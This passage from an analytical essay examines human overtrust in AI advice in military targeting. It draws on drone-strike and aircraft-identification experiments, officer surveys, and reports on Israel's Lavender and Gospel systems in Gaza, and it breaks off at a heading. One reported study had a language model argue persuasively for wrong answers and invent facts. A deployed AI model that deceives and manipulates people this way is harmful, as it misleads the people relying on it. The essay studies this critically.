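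Some lawyers have tried to broaden the ICC standard, for example by treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge, so that an operator who strongly suspected an error could not escape liability by refusing to check. Coco notes that no ICC judgment has adopted this reading, and that the prosecution might still fail to prove intent. A charge of causing excessive civilian harm is also hard to prove, because the prosecution must show that the accused judged the harm excessive, and an operator who left that assessment to the software may never have done so.

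Coco therefore suggests that lawmakers consider a crime based on negligence, or even one with no mental element, with lower sentences than for deliberate attacks. He hopes the threat of punishment would make operators more careful, but they can only be more careful if they have the means. Elish's concern applies here, because a negligence law could make it easier to convict the person who clicked "approve" than the people who designed the software or set the pace of work.

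A court might avoid that result by asking what a reasonable person could have checked in the time available. An operator with twenty seconds per target, as Israeli officers have described, might have been able to check very little. But acquitting the operator could protect the commander who set the pace. Under the usual doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is responsible for crimes that subordinates committed, and if the operator lacked the required mental element, there may have been no crime.

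## Simulated drone strikes in which people reversed their decisions on random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, funded by the US Air Force, in which participants decided whether to fire a missile after hearing a robot's opinion of the target. The opinion was random, but participants usually changed their minds when it contradicted them. A court that asks what a reasonable operator would have done needs some idea of how ordinary people behave in this situation.

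### Eight pictures in five seconds

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them images of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The researchers also told them that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so participants could not protect the innocent by never firing.

Each participant then sent a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each one, eight grey aerial pictures of buildings appeared one at a time for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a tick, which marked enemies, and four carried a tilde (~), which marked civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

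The participant chose "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then agreed with the participant in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of the right answer. The participant chose again and gave a new confidence rating. After the robot commented on this second choice, the participant either withdrew or fired, which set off an animation of the site exploding. Participants did not learn whether they had been right.

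The robot had told participants that it could process such images but might make mistakes, and that the final decisions were theirs. In fact, its software did not process images.

The first experiment involved 135 students. About half sat near a life-size humanoid robot, and the others saw the same robot projected on a screen. The second involved 423 American adults online, who worked with the animated humanoid, a talking box fitted with cameras, or the same box displaying its verdicts as text.

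### How often people switched

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Fired or withdrew contrary to their first identification, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
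| Change in confidence when the robot agreed and they kept their answer | +16 points | +16 points |
| Change in confidence when the robot disagreed and they kept their answer | −9 points | −8 points |

The robot's advice was random, so its agreement was no evidence that people were right, but it still made them considerably more confident. This could matter in a targeting unit even if nobody changes an answer, because an analyst who passes on a wrong identification with extra confidence gives the commander less reason to question it.

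Students who switched to the robot's answer were not very confident before or after the change. Their average confidence was 49 before the robot disagreed and 48 after they switched. Students who kept their original answer had started at an average of 66.

People were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that real operators might therefore resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold back. But these participants had formed their own view before they received the robot's advice, whereas an analyst reviewing a nomination usually starts with a place that the software has already labelled a target.

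The robot's physical presence made no difference to how often people switched. Its design had a small effect. Online participants switched in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking box and 65.1% with the text display. Machines that talked with participants were slightly more persuasive, but a human-like body added nothing. The test of human-likeness was weak, however, because participants rated even the humanoid as slightly more machine-like than human.

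### What the random advice cost

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's announcement of the results, puts accuracy at about 70% before the advice and about 50% after it. Those figures are roughly right for trials in which the robot disagreed with the student, but they overstate the overall loss. When the robot agreed, students almost always kept their answers, so their accuracy stayed at about 72%. Across all trials, accuracy fell from 72% to about 63%. Over 12 destinations, the average student made about 4.5 wrong identifications instead of 3.3.

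The published figures also show how well students resisted bad advice. Let *a* be their accuracy before the advice, *c* the share of correct answers they abandoned when the robot disagreed, and *w* the share of wrong answers they abandoned. Then

share of answers changed = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*

accuracy afterwards = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*.

Initial accuracy of 72.1%, a 58.3% rate of changed answers and final accuracy of 53.8% imply that students changed about 53% of their correct answers and about 72% of their wrong ones. They were therefore not switching blindly. If they had switched at the same overall rate regardless of whether they were right, their accuracy would have fallen to 46%.

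If the trials in which the robot agreed with the students are included, the students' final identifications were right about 91% of the time when the robot was right, but only 34% when it was wrong. If they had relied on memory alone, both figures would have been about 72%. They rejected about a third of the robot's wrong recommendations (*d* = 0.34 in the notation used earlier for reviewers) and about a tenth of its right ones (*f* = 0.09).

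The figures for the online experiment are inconsistent. Holbrook and colleagues report that these participants, too, were less likely to abandon correct answers than wrong ones. If so, their accuracy after disagreement should have been above 45%, not 41.3%. If 41.3% is the error, the random advice lowered their accuracy by at most about 20 percentage points when the robot disagreed, and about 10 points across all trials.

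### Was it unreasonable to switch?

The online participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were, rating its ability 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own 2.9. A person who half-remembers a picture should change their answer if they think the adviser is more likely to be right, so it made sense for participants to switch when unsure. Any mistake lay mainly in what they believed about the robot.

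Holbrook and colleagues point out that participants could have inferred the robot was faulty, since it said it could make mistakes and disagreed with them half the time. But twelve trials give little evidence either way. A robot that was right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the participant's, would still have contradicted a person with 72% accuracy in about a third of trials. By chance, about one in six such people would have been contradicted in at least six of the 12 trials. An unsure participant could easily blame the disagreements on their own memory. The researchers had also presented the robot as a partner that would help, and a warning that a partner can make mistakes does not suggest that its advice is random.

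Calling this automation bias is also difficult because Holbrook's participants had nothing to check except a fading memory, while the students in Skitka's flight simulator could have looked at a gauge. Holbrook's participants were much more like an operator who glimpsed a vehicle before it went under trees than an analyst who could open another photograph but doesn't.

Holbrook's laboratory has since studied how people respond to robots in virtual-reality emergencies, including fires with smoke and heat. According to UC Merced's profile *How I AI*, robots led people past clearly marked exits, and in one study more than half of the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. This looks more like automation bias, because a marked exit is good evidence against the robot's advice. But the profile gives no sample sizes and mentions no comparison with human guides, so this evidence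 is only suggestive.

Participants may also have given in to social pressure. The robot thanked people who changed their minds to agree with it and kept disagreeing with those who did not. Liel and Zalmanson (2025) propose in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* that people sometimes adopt an algorithm's advice because their workplace or social group treats it as legitimate, even if they do not think its judgement is better. This kind of pressure was probably a minor cause in Holbrook's experiments, because people who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more often, and the text display was nearly as influential as the talking machines.

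The participants were not soldiers, and nobody was in danger. Their reluctance to switch to killing suggests that they took the simulation seriously. However, Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that remembering a symbol does not resemble military target identification, and they say researchers should repeat the work with trained people.

### Trainee officers who ignored the machine

The previous section's experiment with labelled battlefield scenes had a very different result. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner who controlled a weapon remotely to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission.

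The trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger appeared near the colleagues. In one setting the stranger pulled out a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. Trainees had orders to fire, by clicking a mouse, only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of Athena AI, commercial software that marks and names objects on a screen. The researchers made the labels wrong in half of the labelled versions.

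The labels had no effect on the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for the other 27. The labels still made no significant difference to the share of correct decisions.

| Labels on the clip | Clear footage (54 trainees) | Blurred footage (27 trainees) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
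| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

These figures come from a fuller report by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, who present them as results for the rifle-and-camera setting. However, the figures match the averages for all the clips.

With clear footage, trainees did less than three percentage points better with correct labels than with wrong ones. The equivalent gap for Holbrook's students was 57 points (91% with correct advice, 34% with wrong advice). The Australian sample is too small to rule out a gap of about ten points, but a gap of 57 would very probably have shown up.

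Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees discounted the labels because the briefing had warned them about errors. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's robot also said it could be wrong. Their other suggestion, that people prefer what they can see for themselves, fits both experiments better. The trainees could watch the stranger while deciding, so they could catch the software's mistakes, whereas Holbrook's participants had no way of noticing the robot's. Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the labels after the first error they noticed.

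The trainees were right to ignore the labels, which were wrong half the time, but they often misjudged what they saw. The camera had an unusual shape, and many apparently took it for a weapon. According to the researchers' statistical model, trainees watching clear footage with wrong labels made the correct decision about a person in military clothing 94% of the time if the person held a rifle. If the person held the camera, they correctly chose not to shoot only 32% of the time. In blurred footage, the figures were 87% and 20%.

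Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the trainees were hesitant to shoot. They report that with clear footage, trainees made the right decision 96% of the time when they should have held fire, and 69% of the time when they should have fired. These figures contradict the camera results. They would match if they instead meant that 96% of decisions to hold fire were right, and 69% of decisions to fire. In that case, trainees fired in about two-thirds of the clips, and nearly a third of their shots were at people who posed no threat.

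The trainees' independence from the machine therefore did not ensure that they were careful. A correct label could have prevented some of these shootings if trainees had believed it, yet correct labels brought no detectable improvement. The model uses the same label effect whatever the stranger was holding, so it may not capture some benefit in the camera clips. Even so, the experiment gives reason to worry about algorithm aversion, because soldiers who give up on an aid after its first mistakes may also ignore it when it correctly identifies a civilian.

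### Advice from language models

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Undergraduates answered two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a language model the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. For each student, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student about a question the student was unsure of.

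| Share of students who adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation | Model had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Students received no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Without feedback, students followed a model that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times. Those who had used the bad model rated it as wrong somewhat more often, but this suspicion did not affect whether they followed it. The result supports the view that Holbrook's participants could not have recognised the robot's advice as random. It is also relevant to analysts who never learn what a bomb hit.

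People also gave way when they were confident. In an experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues made the model argue against an answer that the student had got right and felt about 95% sure of. Among students without feedback, 38% abandoned their correct answer if the model had been right before and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that chance could explain. Among those with feedback, 67% did so if the model had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Feedback therefore helped people resist an adviser with a bad record, but made them more likely to accept the first mistake of an adviser with a good one. A force that told analysts only how accurate its software had been could make them more likely to accept its mistakes in the same way.

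Across this experiment, conversation with the model persuaded 42% of students to give up the correct answer, while a one-line message stating the wrong answer persuaded 17%. A target nomination with a fluent written justification might similarly be harder to reject than a bare label. However, the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, so the 42% is not an estimate of how often ordinary software would change people's minds.

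Holbrook's participants also had to choose between "enemy" and "ally", when an analyst might prefer to report that the evidence is insufficient. Allowing that answer may protect against bad advice less than it seems to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. They almost stopped declining when they had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. They gave more wrong answers than people without the advice, and felt more confident about them.

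### Would a human adviser have done the same?

Neither of Holbrook's experiments included a human adviser, so it is unclear how much of the effect was due to the adviser being a machine. The researchers say it is uncontroversial that unsure people tend to change their minds when someone disagrees, but they were struck by how often it happened.

A better test would add a group that received the same random opinions, in the same words, from a person. If that group switched just as often, the experiments would be evidence about advice in general. Random advice would be no less dangerous, but it would make little sense to train analysts to doubt software while they still accepted a colleague's guess. Another group should answer twice without advice, to show how many people switch anyway.

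Later comparisons of human and machine advisers have given mixed results. Tossell and colleagues found that American cadets followed a robot and a human about equally, but the cadets faced a moral dilemma with no correct answer. Jones and colleagues found that students trusted a language model more than a human adviser (83% against 65%), but the human advisers were other participants who made their own arguments, so the model may simply have argued better. Nobody appears to have repeated the drone task with a human adviser, but an experiment with West Point cadets has compared advice from an algorithm and a human analyst on identifying targets.

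## Aircraft identification tests with the public and with West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft identification task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. Unlike the simulated drone strikes, the task compared machine advice with human advice, and in half the rounds the picture had enough detail to work out the right answer.

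### Three features and a few seconds

Participants saw an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or enemy. They had a guide that listed three features to compare: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and were told after each one whether they were right. They then did ten rounds with a limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, the features were only partly hidden. In the five harder rounds, a whole feature could be missing, so participants might have no way to check the advice they received.

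After giving a first answer in each round, participants could accept or ignore an identification from a "team member", which was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions said the team member had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer, so the experiments cannot show how often people would have changed their answers without advice.

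In the nine-country survey, people changed 23% of their answers after advice. With two possible answers, random advice contradicts a person half the time. If people rarely changed answers that matched the advice, they changed about 46% of the answers it contradicted. Holbrook and colleagues recorded higher rates of 58% and 67%.

People switched their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still being tested, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. The cadets switched at almost the same rate for AI and human advice (6.5% and 6.1%). At least on this task, much of the apparent deference to machines may be a general tendency to follow advice.

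### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They compared this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. Their statistical model gave the following chances that a person would switch after AI advice.

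| Background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as following AI news | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming or using AI applications | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall matches the prediction, but the estimate for the highest scores is less certain than it looks in the table. The published coefficients imply that the 16% on the combined index is for a perfect score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the model's estimate is about 19%, close to where the curve starts. The model also puts the peak at a score of about 0.42, while three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. If that is right, the people who relied on AI most knew more about it than most of the public did. The simple averages peak at a lower score, around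 0.2, and also fall among people with higher scores, so the rise and fall is not just a product of the model's formula.

A bigger difficulty is that the curve measures how often people switched answers, not how often they were wrong. Since half the advice was right, a person who switched less often may have resisted bad advice or ignored good advice. Horowitz and Kahn give better evidence about judgement in an appendix, which separates switches that corrected a mistake from switches that replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of helpful switches rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. This supports the idea that understanding AI helps people decide when to follow it, though people who know about AI may also differ in other ways, such as general education.

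### How often cadets followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at AI advice in the easier rounds.

| | Young civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
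| Did not switch to a right AI answer | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% must be shares of all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, the expected number of such trials is 1,560, close to the 1,592 counted. About half of the 1,592, or 796, would have had wrong advice, which makes the rate among those trials 18% (143 out of 796). For the cadets, it is 8% (20 out of about 258).

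The estimates in the last row are about twice as high because they come from a regression that used only trials with wrong advice. The regression also adjusted for practice scores, AI background, beliefs about AI, age and sex. The 95% confidence intervals run from 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians and from 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the cadets made only 20 of these errors, so their true rate could be 50% lower or higher than the estimate.

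### What the 45% figure counts

Kahn and colleagues counted every failure to switch to a right answer as "algorithm aversion". They concluded that both the public and the cadets rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias had not made them more willing to follow good advice.

The figures do not support this conclusion. If the AI was right in only half of the trials, then 45% of all trials is about 90% of the trials in which it was right. Such a number could arise without any distrust of the AI, because a participant who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would also count as not switching. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but that would leave only about 780 civilian trials, not 1,592. They do acknowledge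 that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

A rough adjustment is possible if first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as practice answers. Of the roughly 796 civilian trials with right advice, about 414 would have started with the right answer. In the other 382 or so, the AI would have corrected a wrong answer, and civilians would have rejected about 304 of those corrections, or 80%. For the cadets, the same calculation gives about 30 rejections out of 59, or roughly half.

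These corrected rates are uncertain. The cadets' rate is based on few trials and would change a lot if the split between right and wrong advice were slightly uneven. Time pressure may also have changed the accuracy of first answers. Still, the calculation shows that two groups with almost identical published rates of "aversion" could differ greatly in how often they rejected a useful correction. It also suggests that real algorithm aversion was common in both groups, even though neither could see any record of failure by the source of the advice.

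### Switching less is not judging better

A participant who never changed an answer would have made no commission errors in this experiment. Because the advice was no better than a coin toss, keeping every initial answer would also have been a good strategy for anyone who could identify aircraft better than chance. But if the software had been right 90% of the time, a participant who was right 77% of the time without it would have done better by always following its advice.

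Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the young civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets had learned "justified confidence", which amounts to calibrated trust. This is a stronger argument than the low switching rate.

Cadets who gave more weight to the adviser described as well tested were acting sensibly, since testing is normally a reason to trust a system more. But that adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the extra weight did not make them better calibrated to the advice they received. In a targeting unit, the same habit would help if the label came from honest tests under similar conditions, but it would do harm if the supplier had tested the software under easier ones.

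The published switching rates are also inconsistent. The summary tables give 23% for the young civilians and 14% for the cadets, but the text gives 11.6% and 6.5%. The rates by adviser and label belong to the lower set. Cadets switched less than the young civilians in both sets, but the absolute rates are uncertain.

Skill at identifying aircraft may matter more than any of this. Assume again that first answers were as accurate as practice answers. In 100 trials with wrong AI advice, civilians would have started with the same wrong answer as the AI in 48 and switched to it in about 18 more, for a total of 66 wrong identifications. Cadets would have made 31, with 23 initial mistakes and 8 switches. Recognising aircraft would then account for 25 points of the cadets' 35-point advantage, and resisting wrong advice for the other 10. Both kinds of error put the aircraft in equal danger.

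### Whether military education made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching helps explain the result. All cadets learn about working with AI, and the academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets scored an average of 0.53 out of 1 on the AI knowledge quiz, compared with 0.27 for the civilians. The cadets were also more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the civilians agreed.

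The study did not train anyone. Defense One headlined its 2026 article *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, but the researchers write that they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The evidence that AI knowledge made the cadets less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice is weak. In the regression, AI background had no significant effect on following wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for it. The earlier curve doesn't clearly predict the cadets' restraint either. They averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the background index, almost exactly where the 2023 model put the peak of switching. They fall beyond the peak only in the simple averages.

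Practice scores suggest another explanation. The young civilians got 52% right, when guessing would get 50%, so they had barely learned the task even with feedback and unlimited time. Some may not have understood the guide, or just clicked through to finish the survey. Cadets who could identify the aircraft had less reason to want help.

The regression also adjusted for practice scores and found no significant effect, but that does not rule out this explanation, because skill could have two effects that cancel out. Skilled people should be harder to persuade, but they also start with more right answers that wrong advice can spoil. In the nine-country survey, each extra correct practice answer went with about one percentage point less switching after AI advice, which would explain only one or two points of the difference between cadets and civilians. This probably understates the importance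 of skill, since five questions measure it poorly. Someone guessing on all five would get at least four right almost one time in five.

The public also took the survey earlier than the cadets, in 2022 rather than May 2025. By 2025, many students had seen chatbots give fluent but wrong answers, and a civilian group tested then might have been more cautious too. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores reflect the spread of AI tools since 2022.

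Motivation is harder to adjust for. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, and the 236 who volunteered received a tiny amount of course credit. They expected to become officers who might use such systems. The civilians came from nine countries and had no comparable stake. West Point could separate these influences by testing new cadets before their AI lessons, assigning some classes to take the lessons earlier, and then testing everyone again.

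Whatever the cause, the difference between the groups weakens Horowitz and Kahn's defense of using the public in the original survey. They had argued that there was no reason to expect people who identify aircraft for a living to behave differently. If even students at a military academy scored 25 points higher during practice and followed wrong advice less than half as often, the nine-country rates are a poor guide to how trained operators would behave.

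The experiment also did not test omission errors. In every round, participants saw an aircraft and had to make a decision, so they never had to notice one that the software had missed. When no advice arrived, the round ended with their first answer.

Studies of other military samples do not suggest that cadets resist advice in general. Advice swayed cadets in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* and in the experiment by Tossell and colleagues, though not in Salatino and colleagues' timed drone task. Of the 30 cadets in Tossell's experiment who at first changed their judgement about sacrificing soldiers or civilians, 16 returned to their original answer after hearing the opposite advice, and 14 settled on a new one. Cadets may resist advice about identifying aircraft but be much easier to persuade about whose lives to risk.

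Nearly all of these participants were students. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their test with non-commissioned officers, other services, and mid- and late-career officers, who may have been taught less about AI but have more experience with equipment that fails.

### Officers who support weapons they do not trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about trust but did not test their behaviour. Each officer read several invented cases in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. The cases varied at random in nine respects, including the system's precision, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians killed, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each mattered.

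On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. They also trusted AI less when people operated it manually than when control was shared, so more human control did not always increase trust. Average trust rose from 0.59 for the least precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise, and it was higher with American or international regulation than without it. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

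Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which fell to an average of 0.47 in the cases with the most deaths. A weapon can work as intended and still kill many civilians, so these ratings partly measure approval of the outcome, not just confidence in the machine.

Lushenko argues that the results contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. They show that officers distinguish between systems when they have time to read a description of each. But an officer who is sceptical in a questionnaire may still follow a recommendation during an attack, as Skitka's students did in the flight simulator. Real software also rarely comes with an accurate statement of its precision against the next target.

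A different problem is that officers can approve AI-enabled weapons they do not trust, as Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that service members doubted the merits of working with AI in a war against a major power. In a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko explains that military leaders describe AI as essential to keeping an advantage over adversaries, and senior officers learn to support it whatever they privately think.

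He also said that cadets can be trained to trust arrangements in which AI directs human soldiers. If so, military education could increase over-trust or reduce it, depending on what instructors teach. The philosopher Robert Sparrow added that people who grow up with a technology may become less critical of it without understanding it better. This is a reason to be cautious about Kahn and colleagues' suggestion that cadets' familiarity with AI protects them.

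Approving a particular strike is a different decision from supporting the purchase or use of a weapon. But if officers in a targeting unit feel the same pressure, they could rubber-stamp recommendations while privately doubting the software. More training on the software's errors would do little to help them. They would need to know that their superiors will accept a refusal.

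## Lavender and the reported twenty-second approvals in Gaza

In April 2024, Israeli intelligence officers said that they had approved air strikes on suspected militants in Gaza after about twenty seconds, checking only that the person was a man. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported their accounts in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. The six unnamed officers had all served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, and had used AI themselves to find targets. If their accounts are accurate, they describe a clear case of rubber-stamping. It is harder to tell whether they also describe automation bias, because the officers said the army had told them to accept the software's list.

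### How Lavender marked people

According to the officers, the army in earlier wars bombed only senior militants in their family homes, and an officer first had to cross-check the evidence on each one. After 7 October, it treated every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it needed a quick way to identify them.

Lavender's developers gave the software data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned which characteristics these people shared and searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

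A book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, lists clues that a system like Lavender could use, including frequent changes of phone or address. These clues lose much of their value in a war, because civilians who flee their homes also change address and borrow phones. The officers said Lavender wrongly marked police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included civil-defence workers, which would have taught the software to treat some ordinary civilian communication patterns as suspicious.

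### Where the 10% error rate came from

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and concluded that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without checking why the system had marked each person or examining the raw intelligence.

The sample was large enough to be informative. If it contained 300 people, the true accuracy was probably between 86% and 93%. But it measured accuracy at only one threshold, and the threshold changed. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, they attacked people with lower scores. Suppose 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 10% of them are not militants. If a lower threshold adds another 10,000, of whom 40% are not militants, the error rate for the whole list rises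 to 25%, but an officer who remembered the sample would still expect 10%.

Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, a figure B. described as its peak. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If only 10% of the 37,000 were marked wrongly, the other 33,300 would outnumber Hamas's estimated membership. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, but Lavender would still have had to find most of the militants in Gaza while rarely marking anyone else. The error rate at the peak was therefore probably higher than 10%.

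The results from the sample also depended on what counted as affiliation. One source asked whether a former member of Hamas, or someone who helped it without pay, was an operative. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition as those who trained the software, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives.

### Twenty seconds and a man's voice

B. said he spent about twenty seconds on each person, listening for a male voice. The army assumed that the groups' military wings contained no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. He felt he had "zero added value as a human" apart from a stamp of approval. He said officers had made fuller checks at first but stopped when Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. They still needed an estimate of expected civilian harm before a strike. Tracking software, including a program called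 "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a marked person went home.

Workload alone does not explain such a short check. B. said that he handled dozens of targets a day, and even 90 would take only half an hour at twenty seconds each. He presumably had other duties, and officers could not have repeated the old process for thousands of people, but from these figures he seems to have had time for more than a voice check. Another officer gave a different reason, saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, so the army accepted that it would sometimes kill the wrong person.

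The officers' accounts differ on how long this went on. One officer, E., said that mass strikes on junior militants took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved automatic use of the list only about two weeks into the war, and another source said that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking software some weeks later. The sources may have served in different units. It is unclear whether officers used the twenty-second check for hundreds of strikes or many thousands.

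### The Gospel and the demand for targets

Lavender marked people, while a related system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommended buildings to bomb. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) describes the Gospel using interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said publicly that analysts once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

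The number of targets that Israel attacked also rose sharply.

| Israeli operation in Gaza | Days | Targets attacked | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, up to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

At Kochavi's rate, the Gospel would have produced 3,500 targets in 35 days, less than a quarter of the total. Either its output had grown since 2021 or most of the targets came from elsewhere, such as files analysts had prepared before the war. The policy of bombing "power targets", a category that includes high-rise blocks and public buildings, also raised the count. By the army's figures, they made up about half of the 2,687 targets it hit in the first five days. Sources who had worked on such targets in the past said the main purpose of bombing them was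 to put pressure on civilians.

One member of the army's target-production centre said staff worked from a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and believed their superiors judged them by how many they produced. B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." Another officer said that when the pace of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. Under these incentives, rejecting a nomination counts against an analyst even when the nomination is wrong.

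### The army's reply

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said the "system" was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions.

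The IDF also said that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. It said that Hamas places its fighters among civilians, that members of an armed group are lawful targets, and that a clear majority of the munitions used in strikes are precision-guided. It said it investigates exceptional incidents, and it rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

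Much of this reply concerns what the rules require, so it could be true even if officers did not follow them. The army's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, though he stressed that people made the final decisions.

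Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems, but concludes that the evidence suggests the army emphasised speed over accuracy.

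### The dispute over the twenty seconds

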